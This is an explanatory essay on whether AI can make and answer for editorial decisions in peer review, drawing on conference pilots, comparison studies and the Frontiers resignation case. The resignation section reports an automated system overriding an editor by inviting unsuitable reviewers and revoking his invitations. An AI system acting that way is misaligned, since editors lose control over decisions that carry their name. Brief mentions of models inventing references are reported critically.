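# Whether AI can make and answer for editorial decisions in peer review

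## What an editor does with peer reviews

In peer review, outside experts assess a scholarly paper, usually before a journal or conference publishes it. These reviewers, or referees, report on the paper's strengths and faults. An editor reads their reports, weighs the objections, and accepts or rejects the paper. Afterwards, the editor has to defend that decision or correct it.

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are used at many stages of peer review. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, describes uses ranging from summarising manuscripts and writing critiques to supporting the decision to publish. How much of an editor's job these systems could take over depends on what the job involves.

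### A paper's route through review

Researchers in most sciences publish mainly in journals, but in AI research the large annual conferences matter at least as much. These conferences review thousands of full papers at a time on a fixed schedule. At a journal, the handling editor chooses a paper's reviewers, reads their reports, and makes or recommends the decision. The editor's counterpart at a conference is the area chair, who writes a recommendation. A program chair, one of the people in charge of the whole program, then confirms or overrides it.

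A new submission to a journal usually gets a clerical check before anyone judges its science. Springer's journals confirm that the paper is complete, according to the publisher's *Peer Review Policy, Process and Guidance*. At the Nature Portfolio journals, a support team also looks into ethics and conflicts of interest, according to *Lifting the curtain on editorial decisions*. An editor then decides whether the paper is worth sending to reviewers. Rejection at this point is called a desk rejection. The Council of Science Editors' *Editor Roles and Responsibilities* gives the usual grounds: the paper falls outside the journal's scope, misses its quality standards or offers little that is new. At conferences, area chairs do some of this sorting. The organisers of AISTATS, a machine-learning conference, ask them in its *Area Chair (AC) Guidelines* to pick out papers that have unacceptable formatting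 or have also been submitted elsewhere.

Next, the handling editor picks reviewers or delegates the choice to a colleague on the editorial board. Springer expects at least two reviewers for a research paper, including at least one whom the authors did not suggest. A conference needs thousands of reviewers at once, so its organisers assign papers partly by letting reviewers bid for the ones they would like to review. Area chairs then adjust the matches and recruit experts where they see a gap.

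Springer asks reviewers, among other things, whether the paper has flaws that should prevent publication, whether the statistics are appropriate and whether the conclusions are sound. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, gave reviewers from 29 May to 2 July 2025 to write their reports, according to its *2025 Area Chair (AC) Guidelines* (2025). It expected each area chair to read every report, send substandard ones back for improvement and replace reviewers who did not submit theirs.

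Journals and conferences let authors reply to reviews in different ways. Journal authors mostly reply by revising the paper. The editor then decides whether the reviewers need to see the new version, and BioMed Central's *Making a decision* sets a normal limit of two rounds. NeurIPS gave authors one week in July 2025 to write a rebuttal, then a week to discuss it with the reviewers. The reviewers and the area chair then had another week to talk without the authors. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which holds another of the largest conferences, lets authors reply only if their papers survive a first phase. For its 2027 meeting, it scheduled first-phase rejections for 24 September 2026, author replies for 19 to 25 October and final decisions for 30 November.

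To decide on a paper, a journal's handling editor reconsiders it in light of the reports and the authors' answers, then sends the authors the decision and the reports. An area chair writes a meta-review, which draws the reviews together and justifies a recommendation. At NeurIPS, senior area chairs try to keep standards consistent among the area chairs they oversee and, under the *2025 Senior Area Chair (SAC) Guidelines* (NeurIPS, 2025), discuss all proposed decisions with the program chairs. The program chairs' approval is a sign-off, meaning a human's formal approval of a recommendation that someone or something else prepared. They sometimes withhold it. Mao (2025), in *NeurIPS 2025 Area Chair Experience*, recalls recommending papers for acceptance that the program chairs rejected.

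A rejected author may still object. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) says in *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process* that journals should publish an appeals process and have a system for handling appeals. The 2025 schedule that NeurIPS gave its area chairs ends with the notification of authors and includes no dates for appeals.

The editor's involvement also continues after publication. If a published article turns out to be unreliable, the journal may retract it, publicly declaring that readers should no longer rely on it. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership body for journals and publishers, gives that decision to the editor. In The Scholarly Kitchen's *New Guidance from COPE* (2026), Natalie Ridgway, COPE's executive officer, quotes COPE's guidance that an editor who is confident an article is unreliable should not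 wait for the authors' university to finish an investigation. The university decides separately whether the authors are to blame.

### Why reviewers advise and the editor decides

Suppose three reviewers score a paper 7, 7 and 3 out of 10, and the reviewer who gave the 3 reports that the proof of the main theorem fails at one step. The average is 5.7, and two of the three reviewers favour the paper. Both results come from aggregation, which combines reviews by counting or averaging them without judging their arguments. An editor who practises synthesis judges how strong each objection is and checks it against the paper, in this case by reading the proof. If the step fails, the theorem remains unproved despite the two high scores. If the reviewer misread a definition, the editor can set aside both the objection and the 3.

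Editorial guidance mostly favours synthesising reviews over averaging scores or counting votes. Springer warns authors that a single reviewer's concern may lead to rejection, which no rule of averaging or majority voting would allow. It also tells editors to rely on reasoned comments and to discount short reports that recommend a verdict without a rationale. NeurIPS told its area chairs in 2025, "Don't focus too much on the scores", and added that a reviewer's stated confidence may be largely a measure of personality. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) asks area chairs to write a short initial meta-review before the authors reply, separating the concerns that could decide the outcome from those that could not. Critical concerns include a possibly incorrect proof or an important missing comparison, but not a request for an experiment that the area chair thinks irrelevant, which the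 authors may ignore.

Combining the reviews into one judgement gives one person a good deal of power, and not everyone who has held the post is comfortable with that. *That review is so… meta* (2019), a blog post by an area chair for NeurIPS 2019, describes two ways to understand the meta-review. It can be the area chair's own decision, informed by the reviews and by reading the paper. This lets the chair fill gaps in a thin discussion, but it also lets the chair's preferences and biases affect the decision. Or it can resemble the panel summaries at the National Science Foundation, the American research funder, where a neutral scribe records the discussion and the panel edits the draft until its members agree. The blogger leaned towards the panel summary. But an accurate summary of a split panel doesn't resolve the disagreement, so someone still has to decide. NeurIPS now gives that responsibility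 to the area chair, whose job it describes as "to make good decisions, not just facilitate reviewer discussions".

ICMJE does not require a journal to follow reviewers' recommendations, favourable or negative, or to send a paper out for review at all. One reason to have an editor decide, rather than let reviewers vote, is that editors and reviewers know different things. An editor picks reviewers for their knowledge of a subject or a method, so one may be able to judge the statistics and another the biology, but neither the whole paper. The editor knows how the paper compares with others and whether it suits the journal, and can take a reviewer's declared interests into account when reading a harsh report, as ICMJE asks.

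Another reason is that the editor can be held responsible for a wrong decision. Springer holds reviewers accountable for the accuracy of their reports, but most journals hide reviewers' names from authors, and an author who wants a decision reversed cannot take it up with an anonymous volunteer. The editor is named, and ICMJE makes the editor "ultimately responsible for the selection of all its content". Editors can overrule reviewers but are expected to explain why. NeurIPS asked any area chair who meant to overrule unanimous reviewers to write a justification as thorough as a full review, and preferably to obtain another review first.

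### What editors owe, and to whom

COPE's *Code of Conduct and Best Practice Guidelines for Journal Editors* (2011) opens its list of duties with the rule that "Editors should be accountable for everything published in their journals." The 2011 text is no longer current, but it spells out an editor's duties in more detail than most of what came after. COPE kept a code of this kind from 2004 to 2017, then replaced it with a much shorter set of Core Practices, partly because people took "code of conduct" to mean something quasi-legal. COPE points out in *Why the Code of Conduct for Journal Editors was replaced* that it has no statutory or regulatory powers. Its members found the Core Practices too vague, and in the summer of 2026 COPE brought back a Code of Conduct, along with a set of Core Principles for cases that no detailed guidance covers.

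Under that code, an editor owed authors a decision based on the paper's importance, originality, clarity, validity and relevance to the journal. The journal had to publish a description of its review process, and the editor had to be ready to justify any important departure from it. The editor was not to reverse an acceptance unless serious problems came to light. ICMJE and the Council of Science Editors add duties of confidentiality and reasonable speed. A journal that does not intend to publish a paper should reject it quickly so that the authors can submit it elsewhere.

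Editors have duties to reviewers because reviewers give their time, mostly unpaid. The Council of Science Editors asks editors to send reviewers papers within their expertise, tell them clearly what the journal wants, allow enough time and not ask too often. COPE required journals to protect reviewers' identities unless the journal had declared an open review system, and advised editors to stop using reviewers whose reports were persistently poor, late or rude.

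An editor's duty to readers is harder to meet, because readers see only what the editor lets through. The Council of Science Editors expects an editor to make certain that each paper contains the evidence readers need to judge its conclusions, and that the conclusions reflect that evidence. COPE added a duty to correct errors promptly and prominently and to consider cogent criticism of published work. It also required an editor who suspects misconduct to pursue the matter rather than simply reject the paper, even if the journal has not published it.

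These duties conflict. Authors want a fast answer, but readers are better served by an editor who spends another month checking the data. The codes contain no rule for weighing one duty against another, so editors need room to use their own judgment. The Council of Science Editors therefore wants a journal's owner to give the editor full responsibility, in writing, for decisions on individual manuscripts. In *Peer review, editorial standards and processes*, the Royal Society likewise promises that the editor's decision is final and that the society, which owns the journals, will not influence it.

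### Four parts of editorial responsibility

The work described so far has four parts: administering the process, combining the reviews, deciding under uncertainty, and answering for the decision. Administering the process means checking submissions for completeness, finding reviewers, sending reminders, handling conflicts of interest, and keeping the files confidential. Combining the reviews means aggregating or synthesizing several reports and a reply into one account of what is wrong with the paper and how much it matters.

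Even a perfect summary of the reviewers' objections may not settle whether to accept a paper. Many NeurIPS submissions are borderline, meaning that no reviewer is excited about them or has found a major fault. The organisers ask area chairs to take a decisive stand on these papers but also to encourage risk, since a new approach often cannot match the best existing results at first. An area chair who encourages risk will accept some papers that come to nothing, and one who does not will reject some that would have mattered. Which mistake is worse depends on the conference's goals, which the reviews do not describe.

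An editor begins to answer for a decision once the authors receive it. Answerability means being open to a demand for the reasons behind a decision, and being able to defend or revise it. Accountability adds exposure to consequences, such as correction, sanction or loss of office. The Council of Science Editors holds that a journal editor's contract should state the grounds for termination. Area chairs used to face only slight consequences, but for 2026 NeurIPS reserved the right to reject the submissions of area chairs who write demonstrably poor meta-reviews, or to ban them from future meetings.

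Different people may do different parts of this work, and the results can conflict. When the NeurIPS program chairs rejected papers that Mao had recommended, they left the original meta-reviews in place and added a note that the final decision was theirs, made after consulting the senior area chairs, who had ranked the papers. Authors therefore received an argument for acceptance along with a rejection. Mao had combined the reviews and could explain that step but not the outcome, and guessed that the number of submissions had forced the ranking.

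### More papers, and two questions about AI

The number of submissions makes the division of this work urgent. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that AAAI received about 15,000 submissions for its 2025 conference and more than 30,000 for 2026. To cope, the organisers recruited more than 28,000 committee members, nearly three times as many as the year before, and added an AI review, written by a language model, for each paper that reached full review. Submissions to NeurIPS grew from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025). The conference had 1,663 area chairs in 2025, or one for every thirteen papers. Each had a week to finish the discussions with reviewers and another week to complete the meta-reviews. Recruiting more people does not entirely solve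 the problem, because the program chairs found that recruiting on this scale makes the results noisier.

Wang and colleagues conclude that AI can produce reviews quickly and in bulk, but that checking evidence, judging soundness and novelty, and making accountable decisions still take considerable effort. They also caution that a helpful or human-like review does not show that the evaluation behind it is reliable or accountable.

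Whether an AI system can do an editorial task well and whether it can be responsible for the result are separate questions, though people often treat them as one. Experiments can test skill by comparing a model's summaries, scores or decisions with those of good editors, but they do not settle whether the model can be responsible. A human editor who accepts a fraudulent paper has done the job badly but is still responsible for it, which is why the retraction falls to that editor. A program might predict the best editors' verdicts without error, and an author with a grievance would still need to know whom to write to. The two questions overlap in one respect, because answering for a decision partly means giving the reasons that actually produced it, and whether a language model can do that depends partly on its abilities.

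## Screening papers and choosing reviewers

Publishers first automated the administrative part of an editor's work. Software checks a new manuscript before an editor opens it, suggests reviewers and sometimes invites them. The Alignment journal, a planned journal for research on making AI systems do what people intend, surveyed such tools before designing its own. It found that screening tools were the oldest and most widely used.

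### What the software checks

Many checks look for missing items that a journal may require, such as a statement of where readers can find the data, an ethics approval for work on people or animals, or a registration number for a clinical trial. *Authors, editors and peer reviewers supported with launch of new AI tool* (2025) announced a tool from the publisher Springer Nature that looks for these. The news service Knowledgespeak reports that the tool runs 14 checks, including one for research that someone could misuse. An editor examines each manuscript the tool flags before deciding what to do with it. According to the Alignment journal, Springer Nature ran the tool on nearly half a million manuscripts in 2025.

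Plagiarism software compares a manuscript's wording with published text and reports the overlap. Publishers also search for odd paraphrases, such as "unrefined information" for "raw data", an example given by the Swiss research magazine Horizons. These can mean that an author has disguised copied text. Publishers check images for manipulation and for anything that might identify a patient. Marie Soulière, who heads editorial ethics at the publisher Frontiers, told Chemistry World that her team trained a Google face-recognition algorithm on articles to find faces and tattoos, because publishing them may require the patient's consent. She had less faith in tools that detect AI-written text, because an author can fool them by adding a few typos.

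A program can easily confirm that a cited paper exists, which catches references that a language model has made up. It is harder to check whether the paper supports the claim. The Alignment journal found that robust tools for this were only just emerging, and that one commercial product uses only the cited paper's abstract. Springer Nature's citation checker looks only for references unrelated to the manuscript. According to Library Learning Space (2025), the software flags manuscripts with many such references, and the publisher's research integrity staff then examine them. If the staff confirm the problem, the publisher may withdraw the submission.

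Some of these flags are much easier to verify than others. An editor can confirm in a minute that a trial registration number is missing. Overlapping text takes more thought, because a methods section can legitimately repeat standard wording.

### Rejection before an editor sees the paper

Frontiers, an open-access publisher based in Lausanne, checks every submission with AIRA, originally short for Artificial Intelligence Review Assistant. Frontiers launched the system in 2018 and describes it in *Artificial intelligence* as a suite of tools that performs more than 40 checks in a few minutes. Its research integrity team follows up the results before a handling editor receives the paper.

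In *2025 in review*, Frontiers' chief executive, Markram (2025), said the team rejects about 35% of submissions, against an overall rejection rate of 58%. The publisher's undated page *Research integrity* gives about 32%, and an earlier version gave about 45%. Markram credits these rejections to the team, so they are not evidence that AIRA can reject a third of submissions by itself. The team is large enough to make human involvement plausible. Horizons reports that 66 people reject around 40,000 manuscripts a year, about 600 each, or two or three per working day. They must also examine the flagged papers they let through and investigate articles already published.

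Frontiers states its rule in *Technology and platforms* as "AI flags, humans decide." In screening, though, that human may be a member of the publisher's staff, who can reject a paper before the scientist who would have handled it sees it. Honest authors may also find these rejections hard to contest because they may not know which check to dispute. According to Horizons, publishers keep the details of their screening confidential so that fraudsters cannot adapt to it.

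### Matching papers with reviewers

In a 2016 survey cited by the Alignment journal, 75% of editors said the hardest part of their job was finding reviewers and getting them to accept. Springer Nature, Elsevier and the data company Clarivate have programs that rank potential reviewers by how well their expertise matches the paper's topic, how much reviewing they already have, their record as reviewers and their conflicts of interest.

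At a conference, the best reviewer for one paper may also be the best for ten others. OpenReview, which many machine-learning conferences use for peer review, computes an affinity score for each pair of paper and reviewer from the reviewer's publications. It then optimises the assignments while limiting each reviewer's load. A common method maximises the total score across all assignments.

Suppose two reviewers can each take one of two papers. Reviewer 1's match score is 0.9 for paper A and 0.8 for paper B, and reviewer 2's is 0.7 for A and 0.2 for B. Giving A its best reviewer leaves B with a very poor match, for a total of 1.1. The other assignment totals 1.5, so the program chooses it, and A loses its best reviewer so that B can have a better one. Most editors would probably do the same, but whoever sets the program's objective is choosing how to share out expertise for every paper at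 once.

The scores can also miss suitable reviewers. SPECTER2, a model for comparing papers by topic, learned mainly from citations which papers are related. If two research communities work on the same problem under different names and never cite each other, the model may treat their papers as unrelated. The Alignment journal expects language models to do better because they can recognise the same idea described in different terms, and it plans to build its reviewer finder on them. So far it has only anecdotal evidence that editors find such suggestions useful.

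It would not be hard to handle conflicts of interest better than human editors do. Retraction Watch's *Thousands of research studies violate journal policies* (2026) describes a tool that searches publication records for past collaborations between handling editors and authors. The tool found over 10,000 papers from two publishers that broke the journals' own policies. A program can search the whole record of joint papers every time, but it will not find a friendship or a feud that left no trace there.

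### Checking the reviews

Area chairs are supposed to send poor reviews back for improvement, but at a large conference they have little time to do it. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) received 11,672 submissions for 2025 and automated part of this task. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool worked. After a reviewer submitted a report, a chain of language models compared it with the paper and looked for vague comments, possible misunderstandings and an unprofessional tone. Two models drafted suggestions, and others merged, criticised and formatted them. For example, one reviewer who had doubted that a paper suited ICLR received a suggestion to explain why. Only the reviewer and the program chairs could see the suggestions, and the reviewer was free to ignore them.

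The organisers tested the tool in a randomised trial on more than 20,000 reviews. According to the Alignment journal, 27% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews, adopting more than 12,000 suggestions. Evaluators who did not know which version was which preferred the revised review 89% of the time. Reviewers in the feedback group also wrote longer and more substantive comments in the later discussion with authors.

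The 89% covers only reviews that reviewers chose to revise, and a clearer review can still be wrong about the paper. Chen and colleagues surveyed 51 of the reviewers. Those who described their edits had mostly added explanations or used more specific wording, and one reported changing some language but no decisions. The survey found no evidence that the feedback made reviewers feel less accountable for their reports. But 57% of respondents had revised their reviews, about twice the rate in the trial, so the sample probably overrepresents people who took the tool seriously.

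Reviewers at ICLR could compare each of the AI's suggestions with their review and reject the suggestion without penalty. The Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition took a harsher approach in 2025. It banned reviewers from using language models to write reviews, and organisers could reject a reviewer's own submissions if they suspected that a review was AI-generated. A mistaken suspicion could therefore lead to the rejection of a researcher's paper. The Alignment journal is considering a more cautious version of ICLR's tool, in which editors would check the AI's feedback before reviewers saw it. The journal expects few enough submissions to make this practical.

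### The resignation at Frontiers

In June 2026 Michael Okun, a neuroscientist at the University of Nottingham, resigned as an associate editor of *Frontiers in Systems Neuroscience* over AIRA's interference with his choice of reviewers. Singh Chawla (2026), in *Neuroscience journal editor resigns over automation concerns*, gives his account. In early May the journal asked Okun to handle a paper on the dynamics of neuronal networks, and he invited about six experts to review it. Before any of them had accepted, AIRA began inviting other people. Two of those people accepted, but Okun says neither had relevant expertise.

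When Okun complained, Frontiers told him to ignore AIRA's requests and keep looking for reviewers. He did, but when one of the experts he had invited accepted, AIRA revoked all his other invitations. Journal officials told him that they could not turn off the automatic tools, and he announced his resignation on 10 June. He told Singh Chawla that the features were "designed to essentially remove the human editors as much as possible".

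Shuzo Sakata of the University of Strathclyde, another editor at the journal, had already decided to reject a manuscript when the system invited a further reviewer without his permission. He no longer accepts the journal's requests to handle papers. Several other editors told Singh Chawla that they had not had these problems, though some had edited few papers there. Complaints about the system date back to at least 2022, when three guest editors of a Frontiers special issue wrote in Leiden Madtrics' *Reflections on guest editing a Frontiers journal* that quasi-automated invitations had brought in reviewers they considered unqualified. They had to send many emails to get round the system.

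Frederick Fenter, Frontiers' chief executive editor, replied that editors keep full discretion over whom to invite and can pause the invitations at any stage. He acknowledged that this had not been clear in Okun's case. He also said that a human editor always decides whether to accept or reject a paper. In support of the automation, he said that the average time to secure reviewers had fallen by 30% in a year, that 80% of handling editors found it helpful, and that 94% of authors rated their experience of peer review good or excellent.

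None of these figures measures whether the reviewers were suitable. A system that invites more people sooner will find reviewers faster even if it chooses badly, and an author who gets an undemanding reviewer has little reason to complain. Fenter announced an internal review to find out where communication with Okun had failed. Frontiers does not appear to have published the result.

An undated version of Frontiers' *Review guidelines for editors*, which predates the dispute, shows how an editor could lose control of reviewer invitations without choosing to. If the editor does nothing, the system sends invitations in batches after the fifth day of peer review. Editors can see who is next on the list and remove names. They can also gain three more days by inviting three reviewers within three days. However, the guidelines describe no way to switch off the automatic invitations.

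### Where administration becomes decision

Fenter's assurance about accepting and rejecting may be accurate, and nothing in Okun's or Sakata's account contradicts it. But editors base their decisions largely on the reviews, so whoever picks the reviewers influences the outcome. In the earlier example of a paper with two scores of 7 and one of 3, the reviewer who gave the 3 reported a failed step in the main proof. If the software had revoked that reviewer's invitation and found someone who could not follow the proof, a human editor would still have made the decision, but might have received three favourable reports and no mention of the failed step.

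Frontiers' procedure makes this more than a remote possibility. For most types of article, a paper becomes eligible for acceptance once two reviewers have endorsed it, and two people accepted AIRA's invitations to review Okun's paper. Under the *Review guidelines for editors*, editors can dismiss a reviewer, invite more, or recommend rejection despite the endorsements, but to use these powers they have to notice that the wrong people are reviewing the paper. Okun knew the field well enough to notice. An editor who chooses reviewers because they know things the editor doesn't may never realise which objection the reviewers have failed to raise.

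Conferences also let software assign reviewers, with much less protest. These assignments affect verdicts too, but area chairs can correct them, and the organisers do not present them as one editor's personal selection. Frontiers names the handling editor on the published article and tells editors in its guidelines that by accepting a paper they are "publicly certifying" it as a valid scholarly contribution. Okun objects to automated editing with "someone's name" on it. He supports using language models to find experts as long as the human editor is consulted, and he would even accept a fully automated system if the publisher disclosed that AI had done all the editing. Disclosure would correct the false impression of who chose the reviewers, but it would not settle whether the publisher could answer for the choice.

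Automation can take over part of an editorial decision well before anyone accepts or rejects a paper, if its output takes effect unless somebody intervenes. A list of suggested reviewers has no effect until an editor uses it, and according to the Alignment journal, an editor can dismiss a bad suggestion. But an invitation sent automatically reaches a person who may accept it within hours. Withdrawing it then takes time and loses goodwill, and the expert may decline later invitations.

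If a screening tool wrongly flagged one in every hundred of half a million manuscripts, it would produce 5,000 false alarms. Each would take an editor a few minutes to check. If the tool rejected papers on its own, it would wrongly reject all 5,000.

The Alignment journal plans to expand the role of its desk-review tool in stages. At first the tool will only inform the editor. It will look for problems that an expert can check quickly and that someone could show an editor by quoting a paragraph or two, such as a mathematical mistake or an unreliable inference. Detectors of plagiarism and low-quality AI text will also give the editor a reason to look more closely, but their results alone will not be grounds for rejection.

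If the tool proves accurate, the journal may let it return flagged papers to their authors before any editor sees them. The authors would receive an explanation and could resubmit after affirming that they had considered the criticism and fixed any valid problems. This is milder than a rejection, because authors who think the software is wrong can say so and proceed. It still moves work from editors to authors, and the journal considers that justified only if the problems are consistently real, significant and the authors' responsibility. Editors would check the flags in the first stage, which would give the journal evidence on whether this is so. In the second stage, the journal would stop getting that evidence unless editors kept checking a sample of the returned papers.

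## AI reviews as evidence for the editor

A language model can also write a whole review, which gives a handling editor or area chair one more piece of evidence about the paper. Recent experiments provide good evidence that AI reviewers find real faults that human reviewers miss. The evidence that they can identify which faults matter most is weaker.

### The AAAI pilot

The largest test of AI reviews so far took place at AAAI's 2026 conference and covered 22,977 papers. Biswas and colleagues built the system using OpenAI's GPT-5. It produced all the reviews in less than a day and cost under $1 per paper, which OpenAI paid as a sponsor. The AI reviews were clearly labeled, contained no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewers. Each appeared beside at least two human reviews in the first phase, so area chairs could use it when deciding which papers should advance.

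Simply asking a model to review a paper does not produce a good review, so the team divided the work into stages. Software first converted each PDF to marked-up text, because GPT-5 had misread equations and tables in the PDFs. GPT-5 then examined the paper in five stages, keeping its earlier findings in view:

1. Story: whether the paper addresses a real gap in earlier work and its evidence supports its main claim.
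2. Presentation: whether a researcher could follow the text easily.
3. Evaluations: whether the comparisons, data and statistics are adequate. The model could run code to check.
4. Correctness: whether the equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables are right. Here too it could run code.
5. Significance: how the paper compares with closely related published work, which the model searched for on the web.

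GPT-5 drafted a review from these findings. It then checked its draft against the paper for unsupported claims and factual mistakes, and wrote a final version. A second OpenAI model checked the finished reviews for offensive language, bias, missing sections and anything that revealed the authors' identities, and team members inspected the reviews it flagged. This model did not see the papers, so it could not check whether a criticism was correct. The team also checked 1,356 citations in a sample of 100 reviews and found one mistake, a real paper listed under the wrong venue.

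To test whether the stages helped, Biswas and colleagues had a model insert 783 errors into papers from the previous year's conference, using 120 papers and putting each error in a separate copy. A single prompt caught 43% of the errors, and the full system caught 64%. The system did best on correctness errors, catching 76%.

### What authors and reviewers thought

The team then surveyed authors and committee members and received 5,834 responses, each about one AI or human review. Respondents rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria. On a scale from −2 to 2, the largest lead was 0.67, for identifying technical errors, followed by 0.61 for raising points the respondent had not considered. But they also thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38), contain technical errors of their own (by 0.22) and make wrong or unhelpful suggestions (by 0.11).

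The same reviews were better at finding technical errors but also more prone to making them. A review that makes more technical claims has more chances to do both, and it gives an area chair more to check.

People chose whether to answer the survey and knew which reviews came from the AI, so their attitudes to AI may have affected their ratings. Authors favoured the AI reviews by a wider margin than committee members did. Area chairs and senior committee members, who recommend decisions, supplied only 129 of the roughly 2,000 responses about AI reviews, with just 12 from area chairs. The survey is therefore weak evidence of how useful the reviews were to the people who had to weigh them.

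Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. While 13.8% said that it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, 55.6% said that it had not.

That 13.8% is low for reviews with such a clear lead on technical errors. Perhaps most of the errors were real but too small to affect whether the paper should be accepted. Reviewers may also have been reluctant to give up opinions they had already formed. And a review that changes nobody's mind can still be useful if it confirms a judgement an area chair was unsure about. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, but the written comments give some support to the first. The most frequent complaint about the pilot was that the AI reviews judged novelty, significance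 and impact poorly, and the next was nitpicking. One author who was otherwise very pleased wrote that the review sometimes "leaned toward exhaustive checklists rather than contextual prioritization".

### Claude against paid experts

AAAI had expanded its committee so fast that its human reviewers may not have been hard to beat. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares AI reviews with stronger human ones. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts well to review academics' drafts before journal submission. The experts read the whole paper and write at least a page and a half. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review as high or very high.

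The experiment covered 124 papers and 134 human reviews, since ten papers had two. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, reviewed every paper under two conditions: with only the paper and the instructions that the human reviewers had received, and with a purpose-written prompt and web search. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, then compared the AI review of each paper with the human one. It preferred the AI review in 132 of the 134 pairs, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). In the other two, its preference changed with the order in which it saw the reviews. Three former editors of leading journals also judged ten pairs each, without knowing who or what had written the reviews, and chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements.

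A separate audit checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. EconoTimes reports that claims were rated incorrect in 57 of 1,039 assessments (5.5%) for the AI reviews and 152 of 956 (15.9%) for the human reviews. A claim counted as incorrect if the manuscript contained evidence against it. Claims that the manuscript could not settle were included in the total but not counted as errors. The audit could therefore catch a reviewer who had misread the paper, but would often miss one who was wrong about the field.

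Because an AI judge might favour AI text for reasons unrelated to its quality, King and Worthington took the judge and the reviewer from different companies. They showed the judge each pair of reviews in both orders and counted a win only if it made the same choice both times. The judge also had to decide which topics were relevant to a paper before it saw the reviews, so that a paper without figures would not be judged on its figures. To test whether Claude was winning on style, they had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style. They also compared reviews of similar length. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, reports that the AI reviews kept their lead in both tests. The overall ranking used only the text of the reviews, but Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, describes a later check in which GPT-5.5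 also received the manuscript and still preferred the AI review in at least 132 pairs.

These controls make it unlikely that polished prose explains the result. They do not rule out that GPT-5.5 and Claude apply similar standards for what a good review contains. In *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, Erz (2026) praises the paper's robustness checks but repeats the criticism that a language model also produced the criteria for the comparison. He adds that the sample was almost entirely quantitative papers, although King and Worthington say it includes purely qualitative studies.

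The former editors are a useful check on the AI judge, but they had not read the manuscripts. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that they could not judge the reviews' scientific depth without reading the papers as closely as a reviewer would. They could tell whether a review was thorough and specific, but not whether it had missed the worst flaw. Working editors are often in a similar position when a paper is outside their field. So the 26 judgements are fair evidence of which review an editor would find more persuasive, but a persuasive review does more damage than an unpersuasive one when it is wrong.

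The instructions given to the human reviewers also limit what the experiment can show about editorial decisions. RapidPeer asks reviewers to be comprehensive and to help the author revise, and tells them not to focus on whether the paper suits a particular journal. King and Worthington contrast this with journal reviewers who search for a fatal flaw on page 3 so that they can stop reading. Such a review does little to help an author revise, but it might be all an editor needs if the flaw is real.

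King and Worthington propose several ways for journals to use AI reviews, but they did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers, how well AI reviews support decisions to accept or reject, or what would happen if journals in general switched to AI reviewing. Turner accepts that AI may now be able to do the reviewer's work of improving papers, but thinks an accountable person should still decide whether a sound paper is important enough to publish.

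### Other judges, other results

King and Worthington cite two comparisons of human and AI reviews of journal manuscripts, which had opposite results. Rajakumar and colleagues (2026) looked at 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open* and found that human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. Zancanaro and colleagues (2026) gave two editors human and AI reviews of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, without saying which were which. The editors rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

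The two findings are compatible, because a review can impress an editor while covering less than the human reviews of the same paper. Who judges the reviews also matters. Li cites a study by Lemberger and colleagues (2026) in which authors preferred the human reviews on everything except clarity and politeness. He concedes that authors may favour whichever review requires less work from them.

One way round this is to judge each criticism separately instead of the whole review. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists, each working in their own subfield, first decided whether a criticism was correct. They then rated the significance of the correct ones and, for those that were at least marginally significant, judged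 whether the reviewer had given enough evidence.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a measure that combined all three ratings, against 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro scored about the same as that reviewer. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated human did, the opposite of what King and Worthington's audit would suggest. But their correct criticisms were more often significant and well supported.

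This is the best evidence that an AI reviewer can pick out important objections, but it is hard to reconcile with the complaints of nitpicking at AAAI. The instructions probably explain part of the difference. Kim and colleagues limited the AI reviewers to five criticisms per paper, and the AI reviewers made 4.2 on average. The human reviewers had no limit and averaged 8.8. A human who adds five small corrections to four serious objections scores worse on this measure, though an editor loses nothing by reading the corrections. The results are closer when whole reviews are compared. GPT-5.2 matched or beat the best human on 48.6% of papers, according to the website of the CMU Paper Reviewer, a tool that the team at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere built from the study.

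All 82 papers were eventually published, so the study could not test whether an AI reviewer would find an objection that should keep a paper from being published. When the AI reviewers made incorrect criticisms, it was mostly because they did not know a subfield's conventions, lost track of material in long papers and supplements, or exaggerated minor issues.

### Why a second AI review adds less

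In Kim and colleagues' study, about a quarter of the AI criticisms were unlike any that a human reviewer raised, so an AI review can add to human reviews. Further AI reviews are less useful because the overlap between two AI reviewers' criticisms was 21%, compared with 3% for two human reviewers.

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, a position paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) treat this sameness as a reason not to let AI systems write reviews at all. They argue that any automated reviewing system must preserve the diversity of expert opinion and prevent authors from raising its scores without improving the science, and that current systems do neither. Even if a system did both, it would still be unclear who is accountable when its reviews fail.

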